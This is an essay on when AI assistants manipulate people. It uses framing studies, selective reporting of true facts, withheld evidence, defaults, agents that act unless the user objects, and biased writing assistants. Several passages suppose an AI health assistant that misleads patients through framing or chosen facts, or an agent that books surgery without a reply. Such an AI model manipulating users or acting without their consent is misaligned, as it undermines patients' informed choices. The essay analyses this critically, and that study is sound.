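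People had to make a hard choice between surgery and radiation. One version gave the number of survivors. Of 100 people who have surgery, 90 survive the treatment, 68 are alive after a year and 34 after five years. With radiation, all 100 survive the treatment, 77 are alive after a year and 22 after five. The other version gave the same facts as deaths, which were 10, 32 and 66 for surgery and 0, 23 and 78 for radiation. Macchi and Zulato (2021) report in *Numbers do not add up!* that 75 per cent of people chose surgery when they read about survivors and 58 per cent when they read about deaths.

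McNeil and colleagues thought that the difference between 0 and 10 deaths feels larger than the difference between 100 and 90 survivors. Macchi and Zulato suspect that many people misread the numbers. The deaths are running totals, so the 32 people who have died by the end of the first year include the 10 who died during treatment. Someone who misses this adds 10, 32 and 66 and gets 108 deaths for surgery, against 101 for radiation. The survival figures are harder to misread, since the 68 people alive after a year are obviously some of the 90 who survived the treatment.

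When Macchi and Zulato repeated the experiment with 150 students in Milan, 81.3 per cent chose surgery in the survival version and 20.0 per cent in the death version. Students of medicine and statistics showed the effect too. Macchi and Zulato then gave another 180 students either the original wording or a clearer one, which said that "22 more" would have died by one year and "34 more" by five. With the original wording, 64.4 per cent chose surgery in the survival version and 22.2 per cent in the death version. With the clearer wording, the figures were 73.3 and 71.1 per cent.

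A third experiment, with 430 people, used only the death version. About half of those who read the running totals said the numbers were wrong, compared with about 11 per cent of those who read clearer wordings. Of those who read the running totals and chose radiation, 45.3 per cent said they did so for its long-term benefit, although more patients die within five years with radiation than with surgery.

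Much of the effect in these experiments therefore seems to come from confusion, though Macchi and Zulato acknowledge that people may have made up their reasons afterwards. The experiment with the clearer wording also had only 45 people in each group, so its difference of 2 points is compatible with a true difference of about 20 and can't rule out an effect as large as the 17 points in the original study. Running totals also can't explain what happens when there is only one figure. In *Framing effects and rationality*, Sher and McKenzie describe it as a robust finding that people accept a treatment more readily when told it has an 80% survival rate than when told it has a 20% mortality rate.

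The confusion matters for AI even if it explains only part of the effect. An assistant that listed deaths as running totals could lead patients to believe that radiation saves more lives in the long run. That belief would be false even though every number was correct, so the assistant's influence would fail the belief-outcome criterion. Whether the assistant also subverted their reasoning depends on whether subversion has to be intentional, since a badly worded sentence can unintentionally make people reason worse.

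### What a speaker's wording reveals

Two descriptions are logically equivalent if neither can be true without the other. Researchers have usually assumed that a rational person would respond the same way to logically equivalent descriptions, so they have treated framing effects as errors. Sher and McKenzie think this standard is wrong because people hear a fact from a speaker who chose how to put it, and that choice may itself be informative.

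Sher and McKenzie (2006), in *Information Leakage from Logically Equivalent Frames*, call two frames information equivalent when a listener can infer nothing relevant to her choice from which one the speaker used. When she can infer something, the frame leaks information. A rational person should respond identically to frames that are information equivalent, but need not respond identically to all frames that are logically equivalent.

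The argument uses simple probability. Suppose a speaker has two frames available, A and B, and is more likely to use A when some condition C holds. Then hearing A should make the listener more confident of C than hearing B would:

If P("A" | C) > P("A" | not C), then P(C | "A") > P(C | "B")

Suppose, for instance, that a surgeon quotes the survival rate for 80 per cent of the operations that are safer than most and 40 per cent of the others, and the death rate for the rest. A patient who thinks her operation is equally likely to be in either group should become 67 per cent confident that it is safer than most if he quotes the survival rate (80 out of 120), and 25 per cent confident if he quotes the death rate (20 out of 80).

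People do seem to choose frames in this way. In one of Sher and McKenzie's experiments, participants rolled a die six times and described the result. Some had a die with one black side and five white ones, and others had the reverse. When black and white each came up three times, 83 per cent of those with one black side said how often the die had come up black, compared with 36 per cent of those with five black sides. Participants tended to mention the colour that had come up more often than expected.

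Listeners pick up on such choices, apparently without noticing. Sher and McKenzie gave people a full glass and an empty one, and asked them to pour water from the full glass into the empty one and then put a "half-full" or a "half-empty" glass on the table. People were more likely to choose the glass that had started full when they were asked for a half-empty one. Follow-up questionnaires suggested that they had no idea what the experiment was about.

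A frame can also work as an implicit recommendation. In another experiment, participants read about either an outstanding or a terrible research team. Both teams had the same success rate, but participants were much more likely to describe the outstanding team by its successes and the terrible one by its failures.

This makes many framing effects look more reasonable. A patient who doesn't know how risky operations usually are has some reason to worry more when she hears "10 in 100 die" than when she hears "90 in 100 survive." If she already knows how this operation compares with others, she learns little or nothing about that from the frame, though she may still learn what the speaker recommends.

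Information leakage less clearly explains choices between a safe option and a risky one. Sher and McKenzie asked people to describe two programmes for an epidemic that threatened 600 lives, one certain to save 200 and the other a gamble. Of those who preferred the certain programme, 81 per cent described it in terms of lives saved, compared with 48 per cent of those who preferred the gamble. The wording therefore gave some information about the speaker's preference, but Sher and McKenzie call the evidence on such choices too sparse for a serious analysis. McNeil's participants also weighed a risk of dying during treatment against a better chance of living five years, so information leakage may explain only part of their choices.

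### Does an AI's choice of frame carry information?

The argument does not require the speaker to have beliefs or intentions. A frame carries information if the speaker uses it more often when the relevant condition holds, and this can be true of a language model. A model trained on human writing may well have learned to quote survival rates, rather than death rates, for operations that go better than usual. In that case, a patient would be right to take "90 in 100 survive" as a mildly encouraging sign.

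But a developer might instruct an assistant always to quote survival rates, perhaps to avoid frightening people. The assistant would then use the same frame for the safest and the riskiest operations, so patients could not tell from the frame how the operations compare. Patients used to human doctors might still take the frame as a sign of how safe the operation is. The accurate wording would then mislead them, much as the cash-discount sign misleads customers in Cohen's example.

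Or suppose the developer trains the assistant to increase bookings, and it learns to quote whichever figure leads more people to book. Its choice of frame now carries information about what persuades patients, not about how safe the operation is. An assistant might also repeat the patient's own wording, giving a death rate to someone who asks about the risk of dying and a survival rate to someone who asks about surviving. Each patient might then mistake her own hopes or fears, repeated back to her, for the assistant's recommendation.

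A developer could test which of these describes an assistant by giving it pairs of imaginary operations that both have, say, a 90 per cent survival rate. The survival rate for similar operations would be 80 per cent for the first of each pair and 98 per cent for the second. If the assistant says "90 in 100 survive" more often for the first, its wording reflects how the operation compares with others. If it says this equally often for both, its wording doesn't reflect that comparison, and any patient who infers that it does is making a mistake the developer could have foreseen.

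### One frame or both?

Suppose the assistant tells a patient only that 90 in 100 survive the operation. Her belief about the survival rate is true and well supported. She also comes to believe that the operation is the better choice for her. If she would have refused it on hearing that 10 in 100 die, the wording influenced that belief more than the risk did, so it is doubtful that she holds it for good reasons.

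The belief may also be unsafe. If the operation is better for her and the assistant could easily have quoted the death rate, she could easily have falsely believed that the operation was worse. An assistant that always quotes survival rates removes that danger, but it would also persuade patients to favor operations that are wrong for them. Those mistakes count against the safety of her belief if we describe her method as relying on the assistant about operations in general.

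On the agency-bypassing account, using one frame is objectionable if it leads her to weigh the risk in a way that doesn't fit her own values, as it did for Gorin's ninety-year-old patient. But if the assistant's wording reliably reflects how safe the operation is, and this is what moves her, the survival frame may pass both tests, because she has responded to a real reason even if she couldn't say what it was.

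Giving both figures is better under either test. Once the patient hears that 90 survive and 10 die, she can't infer much from the assistant's choice of figure, though the assistant still has to mention one first. Giving both may also lose useful information, if the survival figure alone would have correctly hinted that the operation is safer than most. The assistant can make up for this by telling her so outright, which lets her question a claim she might not have noticed as a hint.

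### Choosing which truths to tell

Giving both figures doesn't help when the assistant leaves out other relevant facts. Suppose a patient is considering whether a new surgical technique will leave her in less pain than the standard one, and she starts out thinking the odds are even. Ten facts bear on the question. Five of them each double the odds that it will, and the other five each halve them. The facts are independent, so she can multiply their effects.

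The assistant tells her three of the favourable facts. If she ignores how it selected them, she calculates:

1 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 8

That is odds of 8 to 1, or a probability of about 89 per cent. With all ten facts, the calculation would have been:

1 × 2⁵ × (1/2)⁵ = 1

The odds would have stayed even, and the probability would have been 50 per cent.

She has heard only true statements and done the arithmetic correctly. If the assistant had picked three of the ten facts at random and all three had happened to be favourable, 89 per cent would have been the right answer. Her mistake was to treat the three facts as a random sample when the assistant had chosen them because they were favourable. A transcript would look the same whether the choice was random or deliberate.

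We can also calculate how confident she should have been if she had known how the assistant selected its facts. Suppose each fact has a two-thirds chance of being favourable if the claim is true and a one-third chance if it is false, so that a favourable fact doubles the odds. At least three of ten facts will then be favourable for 99.7 per cent of true claims and about 70 per cent of false ones. An assistant that reports three favourable facts whenever it has them can therefore usually do so even if the claim is false. Dividing 99.7 by 70 gives odds of about 1.4 to 1, so she should have been only 59 per cent confident.

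Her belief is therefore unsafe, which roughly means that the way she formed it could easily have led her to a false belief. If she believes every claim that the assistant supports with three facts, she will believe about 70 of every 100 false claims of this kind. Her belief about the new technique is unsafe even if the technique turns out to be less painful.

This case is harder for the agency-bypassing account. The assistant gave her real reasons and she considered them carefully, so on a literal reading of "bypass," it did nothing wrong. A defender of the account could say that the assistant subverted her reasoning by depriving it of information, or that its influence was hidden because she didn't know how it had chosen the facts. Both replies have some force, but nothing interfered with her ability to reason, and she reasoned well from a biased sample.

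No assistant can mention everything, so leaving facts out can't be objectionable in itself. It is objectionable when the facts the assistant mentions point a different way from the evidence as a whole. In this example, a shorter answer would have been better, because two facts, one on each side, would have left her at 50 per cent, as all ten would have. A developer could check for this problem by asking an assistant about a claim and then, in a separate conversation, about its opposite. If the assistant gives three good reasons for each and none against, its answers depend more on the question than on the evidence.

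Whether the answer is manipulative can also depend on what the patient asked for. If she asks for the best case for the new technique, she has reason to expect a one-sided answer and can allow for it. She may still not allow for it enough, since in this example she would have to adjust from 89 per cent down to 59.

Selected truths can lead someone to believe something that the speaker knows is false. Mitchell and Douglas (2024), in *Wrongful Rational Persuasion Online*, describe Daphne, who has just seen that a nearby shop is unexpectedly closed but wants Charles to think it is open. She tells him that it normally opens at this time, that the sign in the window gives these hours, that today is a weekday and that other customers he spoke to today mentioned no closure. She never says that the shop is open, but Charles reasons sensibly from what she tells him and concludes that it is.

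### Withholding a truth that would mislead

Leaving out a fact can also make someone's belief more accurate. Suppose a patient correctly puts the odds that an operation is better for her at 8 to 1, or 89 per cent. She doesn't know that another patient died from it at the same hospital last week. The survival rate already accounts for such deaths, so the news shouldn't change her estimate. But it would frighten her into dividing the odds by 16, which would lower them to 1 to 2, or 33 per cent. If the assistant doesn't mention the death, her estimate stays correct.

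Breakey (2023), in *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?*, calls this kind of omission rational manipulation. The persuader wants someone to accept a claim that she sincerely believes is true and justified. She deliberately leaves out a true fact that he might take as important evidence against the claim, so that it won't mislead him. He has no compelling reason to expect the omission. To apply this definition to an AI system, we would have to say that the system believes and intends things, at least in a loose sense.

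Breakey distinguishes this from putting the most important evidence first or framing an argument around it. Speakers have limited time, and leaving out a distracting fact just to keep a discussion short isn't manipulation. In the salience version of the surgery case, the assistant supplies all the information and merely keeps returning to part of it, so this isn't rational manipulation. It would be if the assistant hid the unwelcome facts in the small print so that the patient would miss them.

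Expectations matter too. Jurors know that the rules keep some evidence from them, and customers know that a salesperson will mostly praise the product. They can allow for this or look elsewhere. Breakey thinks a doctor's position is more ambiguous. Patients expect her to concentrate on the medical science, but they may also expect her to mention anything they would find relevant, because she needs their informed consent. An AI health assistant is probably in the same position, especially if it presents itself as a neutral source of information.

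Breakey thinks that rational manipulation is wrong even though the listener ends up with a true belief. The listener hasn't consented to it, and it would stop working if the persuader told him about it. It also disrespects him as a thinker, because the persuader decides how he would misjudge a fact and never lets him judge it. And it makes his later choices less his own. A patient who has the operation may have made the right choice, but the assistant made part of that choice for her by deciding which facts to trust her with.

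Breakey answers the objection that people are responsible for their own beliefs and can always look for more information. He says that listeners don't know what they are missing, and that persuaders usually present themselves as frank and well informed. He also thinks that rational manipulation is in one way worse than a catchy jingle. Someone who suspects that a jingle has influenced her can step back and think the matter over, but that doesn't help if she is missing relevant information.

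Stephen John, whose view Breakey discusses, defends such omissions in science communication. He argues that the public has an idealised picture of science, so openness about ordinary practices, such as excluding some data sets, can lead people to doubt well-established facts about global warming. In his view, what experts owe the public ultimately depends on what would improve the public's knowledge. Breakey objects that this treats people's beliefs as things for experts to adjust. He also thinks such omissions can backfire, because they leave the misunderstanding in place and make people resentful if they find out. He allows that good consequences might justify rational manipulation in rare emergencies.

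One way to defend the belief-outcome criterion against Breakey is to treat it as a necessary condition for legitimate influence, but not a sufficient one. The defender can then agree that the assistant wronged the patient by withholding the news without her consent, but must concede that the criterion can't decide every case by itself.

A more ambitious answer is that withholding facts seldom produces beliefs that meet the criterion. If the assistant routinely leaves out true facts that it judges to be misleading, it will sometimes judge wrongly, and patients will then end up with false beliefs. If that happens in one case out of 20, beliefs formed by relying on the assistant are unsafe in the strict sense. Breakey makes a similar point about people, who tend to overestimate their own judgment and how easily others are misled.

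Breakey also says that the listener's belief is vulnerable, because the listener may abandon it after learning what the persuader left out. A vulnerable belief isn't quite the same as an unsafe one, since someone can easily lose a belief that came from a reliable method. But a belief can be both. If the patient could easily have read about the death in the local paper and mistakenly concluded that the operation was wrong for her, her way of weighing evidence could easily have given her a false belief. Whether this makes her actual belief unsafe depends on whether that way of weighing evidence counts as part of the method that produced it.

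The real disagreement is about an assistant that never misjudges which facts are misleading. Breakey says that even an infallible persuader can fail to respect the listener's consent and autonomy, while a defender of the criterion can find no fault with the belief the assistant produces. For a health assistant, Breakey's verdict seems right, because there is usually a better option. The assistant has time to tell the patient about the death, explain why it shouldn't change her estimate, and answer her questions. The decision will then be her own, even if she still gives the news too much weight and may decide worse as a result.

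### When rational persuasion is wrong

Mitchell and Douglas argue that even rational persuasion can be wrong unless something more important justifies it. They say that one person rationally persuades another if she gets him to adopt an attitude solely by giving him reasons for it, he adopts it because he recognises those reasons, and all of this happens as she intends. They count only reasons that she states explicitly, and exclude threats and bribes. They mean this to describe the clearest cases and leave open whether there are others.

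They then list features that can make an influence wrong. It may interfere with someone's autonomy, lead him into a mistake, treat him as less than an equal or harm him, or the person influencing him may lack the standing to do so. Rational persuasion can have any of these features. By their definition, Daphne rationally persuades Charles, because she gives him real reasons and he responds to them, but she also leads him into a mistake.

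One could object that this isn't rational persuasion, because Daphne knows that what she has seen outweighs the reasons she gives. If a rational persuader must also think the evidence as a whole supports her conclusion, Daphne isn't one. The dispute about her is then partly about what "rational persuasion" means. Nobody denies that she wronged Charles, and under either definition, checking that each reason is true and relevant isn't enough to show that a speaker did nothing wrong.

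The stricter definition wouldn't remove all the problems. Mitchell and Douglas discuss an example from Claudia Mills in which a politician talks to blue-collar voters about jobs and to a gay and lesbian group about gay rights, without telling either audience about the policies it would dislike. Mills finds this acceptable because no speech can cover everything. Mitchell and Douglas reply that he also leaves out some topics that matter a great deal to each audience, because raising them would lose him votes. He may sincerely think that the evidence as a whole supports voting for him, but his listeners may wrongly conclude that he has nothing important to say on the subjects he skipped.

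Mitchell and Douglas point out that online platforms make this easier because they can match a message to exactly the audience that will respond to it. Selective truth-telling is also harder to detect online. A journalist could attend all of the politician's separate speeches, but no single patient could compare the private conversations in which an assistant would select its truths.

Their point about standing is the hardest for either test to accommodate. They imagine Bertha, who has just learned she is unexpectedly pregnant, and Alice, an acquaintance with strong views and good arguments about what Bertha should do. If Alice offers her arguments unasked before Bertha has had time to think, she may make it harder for Bertha to decide for herself, and she implies that Bertha can't work it out alone. Speaking up after Bertha has made a firm decision can be even more disrespectful. A close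 friend might be entitled to say things that Alice isn't.

Suppose a health app learns from a patient's records that she needs to consider an operation. An hour after the diagnosis, it sends her a complete and balanced case for having it, with both survival and death rates. She reads it carefully and forms a belief that is safe and rests on good reasons, so the message passes the belief-outcome criterion. A defender of the agency-bypassing account might object that the app rushed her, but it engaged her reasoning and gave her everything she needed to think the decision through. If the message was wrong, it was because she hadn't asked for it and wasn't ready. The same text would have been appropriate a week later, if she had asked.

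## How do the two tests judge defaults?

A default is the option that takes effect if a person does nothing. In the default version of the surgery case, the operation is already ticked on the patient's booking form. The tick may affect whether she has the operation without changing her beliefs about it.

### How much difference defaults make

Lichtenberg (2016), in *For Your Own Good*, cites a pension plan in which the share of employees saving for retirement rose from 49 to 86 per cent when enrolment became automatic. She reports an even larger difference for organ donation. Over 99 per cent of people counted as donors in Austria and France, which treat people as donors unless they object, compared with 4.25 per cent in Denmark, where people have to sign up. Austrians and Danes are unlikely to disagree this much about donation.

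Countries differ in many ways besides their forms, so an experiment is more informative. In an online study by Eric Johnson and Daniel Goldstein, which Lichtenberg also describes, 42 per cent of people agreed to donate their organs when they had to opt in, and 82 per cent remained donors when they had to opt out to refuse. When people had to choose with no default, 79 per cent chose to donate.

*When and why defaults influence decisions* (Jachimowicz, Duncan and colleagues, 2019) combined 58 comparisons between opt-in and opt-out versions of a choice, with 73,675 participants in total. On average, making an option the default raised its uptake by 0.68 standard deviations, or about 27 percentage points where the choice was yes or no. The paper contrasts this with an earlier estimate of 0.31 standard deviations for framing effects on risky choices.

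Results varied widely around the average. Of the 58 comparisons, 46 showed a clear positive effect, ten showed no clear effect, and in two the default backfired. Effects were larger for consumer purchases and seemed smaller for environmental choices. The average could also be too high if researchers left disappointing results unpublished. Jachimowicz and colleagues looked for signs of this and estimated that eight results were missing, but adding them raised the average to 0.80. They advise caution here because one of their checks is unreliable when results vary this much.

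### Why people keep a default

Jachimowicz and colleagues discuss three explanations for why defaults influence choices: changing a default takes effort, people read it as a recommendation, and they compare the other options with it. All three can apply at once.

The simplest explanation for why people keep a default is that changing it takes effort. They may also check only whether the preselected option is acceptable, without comparing it with the others. A tired patient who leaves the box for an operation ticked because it seems acceptable may have formed no view about whether the operation is better for her, so there may be no belief to judge by the belief-outcome criterion. The agency-bypassing account still applies, because the preselected tick literally bypasses her deliberation. Such literal bypassing is rare in other kinds of manipulation but may be common with defaults.

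If the patient takes the tick as a recommendation, as Levy thinks people generally do, she has both a belief and a reason for it. Whether the belief is safe depends on how the assistant decides what to tick. The tick is good evidence if the assistant ticks the operation only for patients who would benefit, but if it does so for everyone, the tick has nothing to do with her case. The agency-bypassing account gives little ground for objecting to an honest recommendation, since she can weigh it as she would a doctor's. Jachimowicz and colleagues cite a study in which defaults had less effect on people who distrusted whoever had set them, which suggests that some people do treat defaults as advice.

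A shifted reference point works differently. People tend to feel a loss more strongly than a gain of the same size, and a default can determine which outcomes feel like losses. Imagine that a patient values the pain relief at 10 points and avoiding the risks of surgery at 8, and that losses count double for her. If the operation is the default, refusing it means losing the relief and gaining safety:

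8 − (2 × 10) = −12

She keeps the operation. If no operation is the default, having one means gaining the relief and losing safety:

10 − (2 × 8) = −6

Now she refuses it. Her values and the facts are the same in both cases. She may sincerely believe she chose the better option, but the tick determined which option seemed better to her, so her belief fails the requirement of good reasons. The tick also made her weigh her values inconsistently, which means the assistant has made her deliberation worse. Both tests therefore count against the default.

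To study why defaults affect choices, Jachimowicz and colleagues had two coders rate how likely each study's design was to make the preselected option seem recommended, make it look like the status quo, or make effort a factor in the choice. Defaults had larger effects where the ratings for recommendation or status quo were higher. The ratings for effort made no detectable difference.

This might suggest that defaults usually involve a belief to which the belief-outcome criterion can be applied, but the evidence is weak. The coders inferred people's thoughts from the design of a form, and few of the studies varied the effort of opting out. Governments do vary it. For example, Chile at one point began requiring a notarised statement to opt out of organ donation, where ticking a box had been enough.

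White and colleagues (2021), in *The Limits of Defaults*, ran four experiments, one with a nationally representative sample, and found that defaults had more influence when people had to decide quickly. When people took longer, the default had little or no advantage. This is some reassurance that people can interrupt a default's influence when they see a reason to do otherwise, as Parmer requires. The experiments don't show that hurried people stop reasoning, since following a recommendation is sensible in a hurry. Having plenty of time also doesn't protect people who don't use it to decide. An employee could stay in a pension plan for thirty years without ever considering whether to leave.

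### A changed choice with no belief behind it

Inertia is a serious problem for the belief-outcome criterion. A patient may leave the box ticked, have an operation booked as a result, and say the next day that she still hasn't made up her mind. Unlike a patient who gives in to pressure but knows what she thinks, she has no belief about whether the operation is right for her, so she has no unsafe or badly based belief for the criterion to identify.

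A defender could say that the criterion covers influence on beliefs and that choices need a separate rule. This is consistent, but a developer who needs guidance on a form that books operations for undecided patients would get none from it.

We could instead extend the criterion by treating anyone who keeps a default as believing "this option suits me," and ask whether that belief is safe and rests on good reasons. But the person may not believe this. If we ask her, she may form the belief in order to answer, and we would then be assessing a belief that our question produced.

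Which defaults count as manipulative also depends on what "suits me" means. If it means "this is the best option for me," hardly anyone who keeps a default through inertia has good reasons for believing it. The criterion would then classify nearly every default that works this way as manipulative, including the standard font in a word processor. If it means only "this is good enough," the belief is often true, safe and well supported, and an assistant could preselect whichever adequate hospital pays it the most without meeting the criterion for manipulation. No reading between these two is obviously right.

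Another difficulty is that what suits people may depend partly on the default. Lichtenberg argues that the options in front of people shape what they want, so we can't assume that everyone has a settled preference before seeing the form. If keeping the default makes a patient more comfortable with it, her belief that it suits her may become true because the box was already ticked.

We could avoid attributing beliefs to people by comparing what they do under a default with what they say when they have to answer. In Johnson and Goldstein's experiment, the opt-in result differed by 37 points from the result when people had to choose, while the opt-out result differed by only 3. By this measure, the opt-in default moved people much further from the answer they would have given. This comparison is useful, but it tests choices against hypothetical answers, so it is closer to Tarsney's approach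 than to a test of safe and well-based belief. Lichtenberg similarly suggests that a good default may be the one a person would prefer with full information and enough time and mental resources to process it, and she adds that no single default will be best for everyone by that standard.

The agency-bypassing account has the opposite problem. It seems to forbid too much, since most of us are glad not to decide everything ourselves. Schubert (2015), in *On the ethics of public nudging*, describes being nudged as partly outsourcing self-government to one's surroundings, and proposes asking whether we can see a given nudge as outsourcing the person would have chosen voluntarily. A patient might happily let the assistant preselect the earliest appointment, but she would be much less likely to let it preselect surgery.

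Schubert thinks that nudges hardly threaten autonomy, properly understood, but he worries that their convenience may weaken a person's capacity to form her own identity over time through the choices she makes. An assistant that preselects an answer to every question for years might have this effect, though a single default is unlikely to.

### Does a default still work when people know about it?

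If manipulation is hidden influence, a pre-ticked box may count as manipulation even though the patient can see it. She may not realise that such ticks sway people, or that someone ticked this one for a purpose. Telling her both would seem to remove the objection.

*Options to design more ethical and still successful default nudges* lists disclosure of intent among the features that affect whether a default is legitimate, and raises the question of whether greater legitimacy makes a default less effective. Schubert accepts that transparency makes most nudges somewhat less effective, but he warns against overestimating the loss, citing work by George Loewenstein and colleagues.

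If defaults largely keep working after they are disclosed, versions of the hidden-influence view lead to different conclusions about them. On Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum's version, a notice would stop a default from being manipulative even if just as many patients booked. Alan Strudler, whom the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes, suggests that it is enough for manipulation if an influence works only because the person is unaware of how it works. A default that would still work if disclosed doesn't meet that condition, even when nobody discloses it.

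A notice should also have different effects depending on why people keep the default. If the patient takes the ticked box as advice, learning that the hospital earns a fee for each operation should make her give that advice less weight. If she is putting off a decision, the notice gives her more to read without making the decision any easier. Disclosure therefore does the least for patients whose reasoning the default bypasses most.

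### The argument that some default is unavoidable

Defenders of nudging often point out that there is no neutral way to present a choice. A form has to treat silence as either yes or no, and a cafeteria has to put something at the front of the line. Lichtenberg concludes that nudging is permissible because it is inevitable, and nobody can have a duty to avoid what is inevitable. A cafeteria manager who arranged the food at random would still influence what people ate. She also couldn't copy what customers would choose on their own, because what they choose depends partly on the arrangement.

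The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy replies with the case of Jones, who is travelling to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that passengers can't help bumping into each other. Jones deliberately bumps a rival for the job out of the door just as it closes. Some bumping was inevitable, but that doesn't excuse the shove. Likewise, people will always be subject to some non-rational influences, but that doesn't by itself justify using such influences on purpose. Grundmann similarly argues in *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging* that even if irrelevant influences are unavoidable, intentional nudging is not.

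This shows that inevitability is no general excuse, but the analogy doesn't fit some defaults. Jones could have stood still, whereas someone designing a form on which silence must mean something can't avoid setting a default. She is more like a passenger who has to lean on somebody when the train brakes and chooses the sturdy man over the frail one. He acts deliberately, and nobody would object. Jones's shove was wrong because he used more force than the crowding required and used it to harm his rival. A default resembles the shove when its designer makes it needlessly hard to opt out of, or picks it for her own benefit at the user's expense.

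Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch disagree, because they think that intentionally shaping someone's choice imposes one person's will on another, while accidental influences do not. Lichtenberg questions whether "imposing" is the right word for influence that falls short of coercion. She also says that forbidding only the nudges people create would let nature take "its bossy and often undesirable course." She seems right about cafeterias, where staff who don't arrange the food thoughtfully will arrange it carelessly.

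Her argument is weaker for AI assistants because they can often avoid setting a default. As she notes, an online form can refuse to continue until the applicant answers, while people can always leave a box blank on a paper form. A health assistant can ask the patient whether she wants to book an operation. If the patient closes the app without replying, she has no operation booked, just as before the assistant asked.

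### A ticked box, and an agent that doesn't wait

If the patient has already decided to have the operation, the ticked box saves her a moment, and neither test gives much reason to object. If she is undecided, it may commit her to surgery before she has reached a conclusion. The agency-bypassing account covers this problem, but the belief-outcome criterion in its plain form does not. The assistant could ask her directly with almost no effort, so there is little reason to tick the box for her.

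An AI agent, meaning a system that carries out tasks itself, can go further than the form. Suppose it messages the patient that it will book the operation on Friday unless she objects. The form at least required her to press a button, but the agent will go ahead even if she does nothing. If she never opens the message, she will have neither a belief about the booking nor a chance to deliberate. If she does read it, she will believe, correctly and for good reason, that the agent is going to book on Friday. That belief could pass the belief-outcome criterion, but it is the wrong belief to assess.

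Acting without an answer is sometimes acceptable. If she has told the agent to keep her repeat prescriptions filled, it can refill them each month without hearing from her because it is carrying out a decision she has already made. In Schubert's terms, she has outsourced the task. But a general instruction to manage her appointments hardly extends to surgery.

The number of actions also matters. An agent might announce 40 actions a day and give its user an hour to stop each one. Each action is then easy to stop, but if she needs two minutes to consider each, reviewing them all would take 80 minutes a day, and she will probably approve most of them by not looking.

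AI writing tools raise a smaller version of this problem. *Think Before You Accept* (2026) reports that most commercial tools let users accept suggestions in a batch by default. In its experiment, students received eight suggestions about their own proposals, four sound and four deliberately flawed, and some students had to decide on each suggestion separately. The same design would work for agents in a simulated setting. If people stop flawed actions no more often than sound ones, their silence can't count as approval.

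### Writing assistants that lean one way

When a suggested sentence appears as people type, they may treat it as a default, though strictly it isn't one, since it disappears if they keep typing. *Reactive Writers* (Bhat, Aubin Le Quéré and colleagues, 2026) quotes one writer as saying, "For me, suggestions are more like a default."

*Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch et al., 2023) reports the best-known experiment on this. People wrote about whether social media is good for society, some alone and others with an AI assistant that favoured one side. Those who used the assistant moved towards that side, both in what they wrote and in the opinions they gave in a survey afterwards.

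*Contaminated Collaboration* (2026) cites later experiments with similar results. In one from 2025, politically biased models shifted people's opinions and how they allocated resources. In another from 2026, biased autocomplete subtly changed users' attitudes, often without their noticing. But it also cites a study by Baumler and Daumé in which writers kept producing stereotyped stories even when the model suggested single words that went against the stereotype.

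To see how the influence works, Bhat and colleagues interviewed 19 people while replaying their writing sessions to them, and reanalysed 1,291 sessions from the 2023 experiment. On average, writers with an assistant took about 31 per cent of their text from it. They had suggestions on the screen for about 110 of the roughly 250 seconds they spent writing. Those with the critical assistant wrote more about addiction, bullying and loneliness, partly because they accepted sentences on those subjects and partly because the suggestions affected what they wrote themselves. Even people who rejected a suggestion sometimes went on to argue against it, so it still determined their topic.

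The belief-outcome criterion gives a fairly clear result for the experiment. Each person got an assistant at random, so someone whom the critical assistant convinced that social media is harmful could easily have had the positive one and come to think the opposite. Those beliefs can't both be true, so a method of forming beliefs that could easily have produced either is unsafe. This applies only to people whose minds the assistant changed, and one could avoid the conclusion by defining the method as relying on the critical assistant alone. A commercial assistant's leaning isn't set at random, but its users are not much better off unless that leaning follows the evidence.

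The requirement of good reasons is harder to apply. One writer had planned to focus on the benefits of social media but accepted the assistant's critical suggestions because "they weren't wrong." The writer had reasons, but the assistant had selected them, as with the patient who hears three favourable facts out of ten.

On the agency-bypassing account, whether the suggestions count as manipulation depends largely on how carefully people read them. Two writers said that after a few sentences they began accepting suggestions without reading them to the end, which comes close to literal bypassing. Most did think about the suggestions, but Bhat and colleagues argue that deciding whether they agreed with a sentence took the place of developing their own ideas. The writers still felt in full control because they could always change the text later, which makes this a good example of hidden influence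 even though every suggestion was visible.

In *How AI writing assistance distorts perceptions of AI users and their opinions*, Röttger, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) studied a case where people do form something like the belief "this suits me." They asked 1,501 British adults to write paragraphs about political proposals, then gave them AI-generated versions to edit until these reflected their opinions. The writers edited only 23 per cent of the AI versions, and preferred the AI version to their own in 63 per cent of cases. About half of those who preferred it said it expressed their opinion better. But readers who didn't know which version they were seeing judged the writers' views to be 4.5 points more extreme on a 100-point scale when the paragraphs were AI-assisted, which most writers had said they wouldn't want.

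This doesn't prove that the writers were mistaken about the text, since their own paragraphs may have understated their views. A better test would compare readers' impressions with the writers' agreement ratings from before they saw any AI text. The study also measured only how the writers came across, not whether their opinions changed.

It does provide some evidence about disclosure. In a follow-up with 669 new writers, some had to acknowledge a warning before they edited the paragraph and again before they chose a version. One warning, for example, said that AI tends to make political opinions seem more extreme. The warnings had no reliable effect on how often writers edited the AI text or preferred it. Instructing the model to preserve the writer's position didn't significantly reduce the exaggeration either. Röttger and colleagues then trained models to select less distorting paragraphs.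 This reduced the distortion, but writers were less willing to accept the selected paragraphs.

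## When is an accurate emotional appeal legitimate?

An emotional appeal works through a patient's feelings, whereas a ticked box can change what she does without making her feel anything. The appeal can use only true statements. In the story version of the surgery case, for instance, the health assistant tells her about a former patient who had the operation and recovered. Whether we should call this manipulation depends partly on what emotions do when people form beliefs.

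### Two views of emotion

On one view, emotion interferes with reasoning. Fear, pity and guilt push people towards conclusions that the evidence doesn't support, so anyone who changes a person's mind by arousing these emotions bypasses that person's judgment. Grundmann seems to take this view of at least some cases. In *The Possibility of Epistemic Nudging*, he says we can persuade people that an action was wrong by directing their attention to its horrible details, and he classifies this as an influence that works through a bias and gives them no reasons.

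On the other view, emotions are one way people notice reasons. Someone who fears a dog takes it to be dangerous, and she can be right or wrong about that. An emotion is fitting when both its kind and its strength suit the facts it responds to. Fear of a growling dog is fitting. Terror of a small scratch is the right kind of emotion but too strong.

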